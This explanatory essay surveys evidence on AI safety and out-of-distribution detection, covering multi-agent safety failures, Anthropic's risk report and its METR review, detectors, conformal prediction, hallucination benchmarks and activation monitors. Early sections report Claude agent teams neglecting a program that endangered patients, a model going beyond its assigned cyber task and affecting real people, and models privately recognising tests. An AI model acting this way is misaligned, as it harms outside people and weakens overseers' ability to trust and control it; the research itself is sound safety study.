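With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. The pattern did not hold when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Observing how a model behaves alone or in one team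 is not enough to predict how it will act in another team.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it endangered patients, and to fix it when they did notice, even though a team had nine chances for someone to act. Staying within an assigned task, which is often sensible, left nobody looking after the program as a whole.

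Across the models, a single agent's safety score was 24 points higher than a team's. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted statistically for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they did not control these behaviors experimentally, and the other Claude model that judged whether the behaviors had occurred had access to each run's outcome. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

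Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined written safety requirements with one agent responsible for safety and allowed to change anyone's work. The written requirements alone hardly affected how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, but they seem to have made the agents' decisions more cautious. A similar remedy worked for teams that wrote business proposals, some for unethical clients. All these results come from Claude models.

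Appointing a safety lead requires someone to design the team. *Worse Together* (2026) studies agents that work for different users and share resources, and finds that giving each user a separate agent can worsen the outcome for the group. Such a system may have no one who can appoint a lead, and its users may not share a goal.

### What the evidence can rule out

Developers now use evidence of this kind to argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behavior generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in some situations. Context-dependent misalignment is harder to rule out by testing, because a model can behave well in every test and still fail in an untested situation. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility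 that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

Some failures have affected people outside a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the British government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organizations.

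Researchers have no agreed way to turn such results into an estimate of risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. The near-copies in Anthropic's own experiments improved the test results far more than behavior elsewhere, which shows that this can happen.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Material missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

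The argument they reviewed relies partly on good behavior in tests, but Anthropic also claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm. It considers its models very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it hasn't detected, but it claims only that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether its evidence supports these conclusions, but they can't check whether that evidence is complete. Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms of future reviews to be different.

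## Detecting that a concept no longer applies

Tests before release can't cover every situation in which a model will be used, so developers also want a check that runs during use. A detector calculates a score from an input, or from the network's response to it, and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Fermi's theory produces a similar warning sign, probabilities greater than one, but only at energies far above those where it begins to fail. Neural networks seldom produce such obvious contradictions, so researchers look for other signs.

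Engineers usually set the threshold using familiar inputs, for example at a level that 95% of them pass. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, but engineers still need to collect unfamiliar inputs to measure what share of those also pass.

### Confidence and energy

The last layer of a classifier produces one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

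probability of class k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The simplest detector flags an input when the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class is low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, report that this detector still competes well with much more elaborate methods.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this detector ignores how large the logits are overall. The energy score keeps that information:

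E = −log Σ exp(z_j)

Familiar inputs tend to have large logits and therefore very negative energies, and the alarm goes off when the energy is too high. Here is an invented case for a classifier that knows only cats and dogs:

| Photograph | Cat logit | Dog logit | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 10 | 5 | 99.3% | −10.0 |
| An airplane | 5 | 0 | 99.3% | −5.0 |
| A cat beside a dog | 9 | 9 | 50% | −9.7 |

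A threshold of −7 on the energy flags the airplane, while a threshold on confidence flags only the picture of both animals, an ordinary input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example. A network was 100% confident about a familiar image and 99% confident about one from a collection of photographed house numbers, but their energies differed clearly, at −11.19 and −7.11. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that the energy score is also easy to compute and has no settings to tune.

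The energy score fails when an unfamiliar input produces large logits. A plain ReLU network extrapolates linearly beyond its training data, so its logits can keep growing as an input moves further away. Both detectors may then score a strange input as more familiar than a real cat.

Developers can also train the network to give low energy to familiar images and high energy to a collection of unfamiliar ones. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that an ideally trained network is equivalent to an ordinary classifier that separates the two collections. For example, if the target energies are −20 and −10, an image equally likely to come from either collection gets −15. Such a detector learns how familiar images differ from the unfamiliar ones its developers chose.

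### Distance and disagreement

Other detectors use the network's internal activity, typically from the layer before the last. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activity, h, lies from the average activity of the nearest class, μ, relative to the usual spread:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each squared difference by that feature's variance and adds the results. Suppose there are two features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An input that differs from the class average by 2 on the wider feature has a D² of 4. An input that differs by only 0.5 on the narrower feature has a D² of 25. If the features are normally distributed, 95% of the class has a D² below 6, so a threshold of 6 flags only the second input.

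This method works badly when a class forms separate clusters. If a network represents cats seen from the front near −3 on some feature and cats seen from the side near +3, the class average is 0, where there are no cats. An input at 0 would still look like a typical cat, because its distance from the average is zero. A nearest-neighbor detector avoids this mistake by using the distance to the k-th closest training example, which is about 3 for this input, but it has to store and search the training examples. The choice of k also matters. With k = 1, a single odd training example makes any input near it look familiar.

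Neither method can detect a difference that the network never learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The idea is that they agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is, and the disagreement score is

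disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

If two networks both assign an ambiguous picture 50% to cat and 50% to dog, both terms are 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. If one assigns 100% to cat and the other 100% to dog, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has zero entropy, so the disagreement is 1 bit.

Networks of the same design can share a shortcut and agree on the wrong answer. More training data can also make detection worse. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of a fixed network and estimated the range of weights consistent with the data. As the number of examples grew, this range shrank, and the detector got worse at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited data from the training distribution, the disagreement would vanish even on unfamiliar inputs.

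### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists who predict toxicity with statistical models formally require a check of this kind. Their models, called quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs), use numbers that describe a molecule to predict a property such as the concentration that kills half of a group of fish. In 2004, OECD member countries adopted principles for judging these models, including that a model should have a defined domain of applicability. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, lets a company use a prediction in place of a test only if, among other conditions, the substance falls within that domain.

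A common way to draw the boundary uses a molecule's leverage:

leverage = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x lists the molecule's descriptors, X lists those of the training molecules, and both include a constant. Leverage is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, and the usual limit is three times the average leverage in the training set. For a model with one descriptor and 50 training molecules, that limit excludes any molecule more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the training mean. Suppose the descriptor is log P, which measures how readily a substance dissolves in an oily liquid rather than in water, and the training molecules have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The domain then runs from about −0.2 to 4.2.

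The model can still fail on a molecule inside this range. Many models of fish toxicity rely on a general effect in which oily substances disturb cell membranes, and log P predicts that effect well. Acrolein has a log P close to 0, but it reacts with proteins and is far more poisonous than such a model predicts. Chemists therefore often restrict the domain by mechanism as well, for example by excluding reactive molecules.

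This practice specifies a regime of validity, which must be defined separately for each predicted property. Chemists can state the mechanistic part because they know the mechanisms of many poisons. Developers of a language model usually cannot explain why its concept of honesty works where it does.

### Unusual inputs and failing concepts

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas will not fix the common detectors, because the detectors measure the wrong thing. They are meant to detect whether an input comes from a different distribution, but confidence and energy measure whether the network is unsure which label to choose, and distance measures whether the network's features for that input look unusual.

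Some familiar inputs are hard to label. Li and colleagues took labeled photographs from ImageNet that show several kinds of object at once. Detectors based on logits, a network's raw class scores, could hardly tell them from images of unknown objects, with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Conversely, networks were as confident about striped textures, which belonged to none of their classes, as about ordinary photographs.

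Across 14 image classifiers, a detector set to pass 95% of familiar images also passed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 images were unfamiliar, the detector would catch fewer than 40 of them and raise 495 false alarms. More than nine in ten alarms would be false, and people who check them may soon stop taking them seriously.

Detectors based on distance can fail because the features needed to recognize that an image is unfamiliar may be mixed with many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues picked the most useful features for each collection of unfamiliar images, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that helped most with one collection made the detector worse on others, so choosing them requires examples of the inputs the detector is supposed to catch. Even a classifier trained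 to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using the features of the largest network tested, fell more than 5% short of a perfect score on one difficult collection.

Adding an "unknown" class has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "unknown" class. The network put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

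Modeling the familiar data directly and flagging improbable inputs can also mislead, as Li and colleagues show with a simple example. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same probability density, although an input of 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the familiar inputs around a huge negative number gives larger inputs lower density and scores 0.92. The right score depends on how probable an input is in both the familiar and unfamiliar data, but only the familiar data are available.

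There is a further gap between being unfamiliar and being outside a concept's regime of validity. All four combinations occur:

| | Concept works | Concept fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A clear photograph of a cat | A photograph of several objects when only one label counts as right |
| Unfamiliar input | A bullet's kinetic energy, from a formula tested on falling weights | An airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier |

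An experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates the difference, though they present it only as a failure of detection. They trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On two other datasets, detectors based on uncertainty missed more than nine in ten of the unfamiliar sentence pairs. One dataset, SNLI, has the same task with sentences from another source, so the model may well be right on many of the pairs, and flagging those would be unhelpful. In the other, QNLI, the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, so the model's three labels don't fit.

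Low confidence seems to work better as a test of whether a concept fails than as a test of whether an input is unfamiliar. For example, a photograph of a cat beside a dog is familiar, but a classifier that has to pick one label may easily pick the wrong one, so a warning is reasonable. However, a detector that relies on low confidence still misses the cases where the network is confident and wrong.

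Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs can also shrink the range of inputs on which it works. When Li and colleagues did this, accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. They recommend that developers decide whether a system should handle a change or flag it. Handling the change is often better for noisy photographs or scans from another hospital.

### When detection cannot be learned

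Some of these problems come from particular detectors, but what any method can learn is also limited. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends results that Fang and others published in 2022. It identifies a necessary condition for detection to be learnable and uses it to prove that in several settings no method can succeed.

The condition requires, roughly, that a single rule can keep both false alarms and misses as low as the best rule for each could. It fails in the extreme case where unfamiliar inputs look exactly like familiar ones. If a share α of the inputs is unfamiliar, accepting everything gives an error rate of α, and rejecting everything gives 1 − α. The system should therefore accept everything when α is 10% and reject everything when α is 90%, for an error rate of 10% in both cases. But a learner that has seen only familiar data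 can't know α, so it has to use the same rule in both cases, and in at least one of them its error rate will be 50% or more.

Real unfamiliar inputs usually differ from familiar ones in some way, and Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard of success. **Uniform learnability** requires a single number of training examples to be enough whatever the data turn out to be. The weaker standard, **non-uniform learnability**, lets that number depend on the data.

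For example, suppose every unfamiliar input lies at least some distance g from every possible familiar one. A system that rejects anything further than g from its nearest training example will work once the training examples are dense enough to leave no large gaps. If g is tiny, this may take an enormous number of examples. Detection is therefore possible in principle, but a developer who doesn't know g can't tell whether there are enough examples, and so can't certify in advance that the system will work.

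### Conformal prediction

A detector gives an alarm or none. Conformal prediction instead gives a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. It works with any classifier:

1. Set aside n labeled examples that the classifier did not train on.
2. For each, calculate how badly the classifier did, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right label.
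3. Sort these scores. For 90% coverage, take the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With 99 examples, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.7. The set then includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the classifier gives a new photograph 60% for cat, 35% for dog and 5% for fox, the set is {cat, dog}.

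The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Ties can only raise the coverage. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which just produces larger sets.

Under distribution shift, the new score is no longer equally likely to occupy every position. If the photographs in use are darker and the right label scores above the 0.7 threshold for 40% of them, coverage falls to 60%. The procedure gives no sign of this drop, because it still uses the old threshold and the right labels aren't available. Even without a shift, the 90% is an average. If nine in ten photographs were taken by day, a system could cover 94% of daytime photographs and 54% of night photographs and still meet the guarantee.

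One repair is to give more weight to set-aside examples that resemble the new inputs. An example's weight is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the old data. Engineers use the same correction for covariate shift in training. If night scenes rise from 50% to 90% of the photographs, night examples get a weight of 1.8 and day examples 0.2. The weighting restores the guarantee if the weights are accurate and the relation between inputs and labels has not changed.

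The weighted method also handles extreme inputs sensibly. If the new input's own weight exceeds a tenth of the total, the 90% threshold becomes infinite and the set includes every label. With 99 examples whose weights average 1, this happens when the new input's weight is above 11. The set is then uninformative, but it doesn't wrongly rule out any label. However, if the old data contain no inputs of the new kind, they can't provide the weight, and an estimate may be far too low.

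Another repair adjusts the target after each answer. With an intended error rate of 10%, the system uses a working rate a and updates it by

new a = a + 0.01 × (0.1 − m)

where m is 1 if the set missed the right label and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers a by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one answer in ten is a miss, so the long-run error rate approaches 10% however the data change. But the system has to learn the right label soon after each answer, and it adjusts only after making mistakes. This suits a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand much better than a single irreversible decision.

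Developers can also assume a limit on the size of the shift. If no event's probability changes by more than 5 percentage points between the old data and the new, 90% coverage can fall no lower than 85%. Justifying the 5-point limit is the hard part, as it was for the bound of Ben-David and colleagues.

### Whether language models recognize what they don't know

A language model can respond to an unfamiliar question by saying that it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models do this on factual questions about law, health, software and other fields. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a hallucination rate:

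rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

It is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, among all those it did not answer correctly, so it measures how often the model guesses when it should decline.

The rates in fall 2026 varied widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

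A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. The test's net score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and from it one can work out how three of these models behaved on all the questions:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% | 54 |
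| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | 48 |

Knowing a lot and declining to answer at the right time are separate abilities. Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than either Gemini model, but about one in five of its answers was wrong, compared with about one in 25 for Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the test, 67, and was right on 79% of the questions. These two figures imply that it was wrong on about 12%, which is more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly. A small model called LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest hallucination rates, 8%.

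The rate also depends on how readily a model guesses, so it is an imperfect measure of whether the model can detect its limits. A model might represent its own uncertainty well and answer anyway because its training rewarded guessing. Guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it on a test that gives no credit for declining and no penalty for errors. The rate also varies with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort. Each model's rate is also based on a different set of questions. Fable 5.2's covers the 21% it could not answer, which are probably harder on average than the 52% that Argon could not answer.

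Models have improved considerably on the net score. When the test first appeared, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy. But the questions have known answers, so the test can't show whether a model would notice that a moral concept no longer has a clear meaning.

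### Monitors that read activations

A system's internal activity may show a problem that the system doesn't report. Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to monitors that look for such problems. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models' answers and written reasoning may become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

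Each probe tests activations for a single concept that the probe's designers chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method. One copy of a language model learns to describe the activations in words, and another learns to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction closely matches the original, so a successful description has to contain much of the information in the activations.

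Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used this method and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked the findings with other methods. This matters because the training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. The descriptions still became more informative during training on three Claude models. In a separate test, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with these descriptions than without them.

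Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activity into text, but Lindsey considers them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. It describes many of the techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, and warns that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

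More fundamentally, such monitors can reveal that a model has detected something odd, such as a test, but they can't reveal a distinction that the model doesn't compute. The CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues studied seemed to have no internal representation of the coin, so a monitor of its internals could not have detected that the coin had moved.

### Asking which concept was meant

Another approach is to train several concepts that agree on the labeled data but disagree elsewhere, then ask a person which one is right, rather than wait for a single concept to fail. An ordinary ensemble may not disagree this way, because all its members can learn the same shortcut.

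DivDis, the version in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), uses one network with several output layers, called heads, that all learn to fit the labeled examples. The method also needs unlabeled examples from the new situation, on which it penalizes the mutual information between heads, a measure of how much one head's answer reveals about another's.

In the factory example, every labeled object is either a red cube or a blue egg. Suppose a new warehouse contains equal numbers of red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs. If two heads both sort by color, each head's answer determines the other's, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If one sorts by color and the other by shape, their mutual information is zero. Two heads that always gave opposite answers would also have a mutual information of 1 bit, so the penalty favors unrelated rules over rules that merely contradict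 each other. A head that gave every new object the same label would have zero mutual information with any other head, so the method also has to control how often each label occurs.

A person then labels a few of the new objects. Labeling a single red egg is enough to choose between color and shape. Lee, Yao and Finn report substantially better performance than earlier methods when the training data left the intended rule very unclear. The method needs some unlabeled data from the new situation in addition to the few labels.

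Armstrong and colleagues extended this idea to an agent's goals by applying concept extrapolation to CoinRun. Their algorithm, ACE, compared images from levels where the coin was in a new place to rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. A person then chose between the two candidate goals, the coin and the right-hand end of the level, which supplied a single bit of information.

A script that just moves right and jumps at random is a fair baseline. Compared with the script, the share of levels in which the agent reached the coin was 3.63 percentage points higher with ordinary training, 9.92 points higher when the agent pursued both candidate goals, and 16.20 points higher when it pursued the goal the person chose.

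The agent with the chosen goal also behaved as though it were seeking the coin. In one level, the ordinary agent ran past the coin and kept jumping against the end wall, while this agent turned back for it. In another, the ordinary agent stayed where it was, apparently to avoid monsters, while this agent went straight to the coin, which ends the level before the monsters matter. Even with the right goal chosen, it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

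Both methods need examples from the new situation before they can produce useful candidates. Exploring 50 game levels is harmless, but an agent that controls machinery or money may do damage while it explores. A person also has to understand the choice between candidates. Two pictures can clearly show the difference between a coin and a wall, but two versions of "fair" might differ only in cases that no single example makes clear.

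### Declining to act and acting cautiously

A system that has detected a problem can abstain and leave the decision to a person. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. If a human review costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $100, the system should refer every case where its chance of error exceeds 5%. This requires a realistic estimate of that chance, which is hardest to get for unfamiliar cases.

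The same trade-off determines which model in the Artificial Analysis test is preferable. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Gemini 4 Argon scores 46. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, Opus scores about 13 and Argon about 42. But Argon leaves half of the questions without a full answer, and someone else has to deal with them.

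Abstention is more disruptive for agents than for question answering, because an agent takes many steps. If false alarms were independent, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate per step would interrupt 63% of 100-step tasks. Stopping can also be dangerous. A self-driving car that meets a strange object on a motorway can't safely switch off, and a patient whose scan goes to a specialist may wait longer for treatment.

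When no person is available, a system can choose an action that is acceptable under every plausible reading of its instructions. Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear the desk, and the values of the possible actions are as follows:

| Action | The person meant everything | The person meant only the rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| Throw everything away | 10 | −100 |
| Put everything in a box | 6 | 5 |
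| Ask, then do what the person meant | 9 | 9 |

Asking is best unless the robot is more than 99% sure that the person meant everything. If it can't ask, it should use the box unless it is more than 96% sure. If the robot can't rely on its probabilities, it can compare the worst outcomes instead, which also leads it to choose the box. Choosing the box loses 4 points each time the person did want an empty desk.

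In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level both lie to the right of the agent's starting point, so pursuing both goals was a reasonable compromise. It improved on ordinary training by about half as much as having a person choose the goal did. But the compromise protects only against interpretations the system has considered. If the desk belongs to someone else and the robot should not touch it, the box is also a mistake, and neither column of the table includes that possibility.
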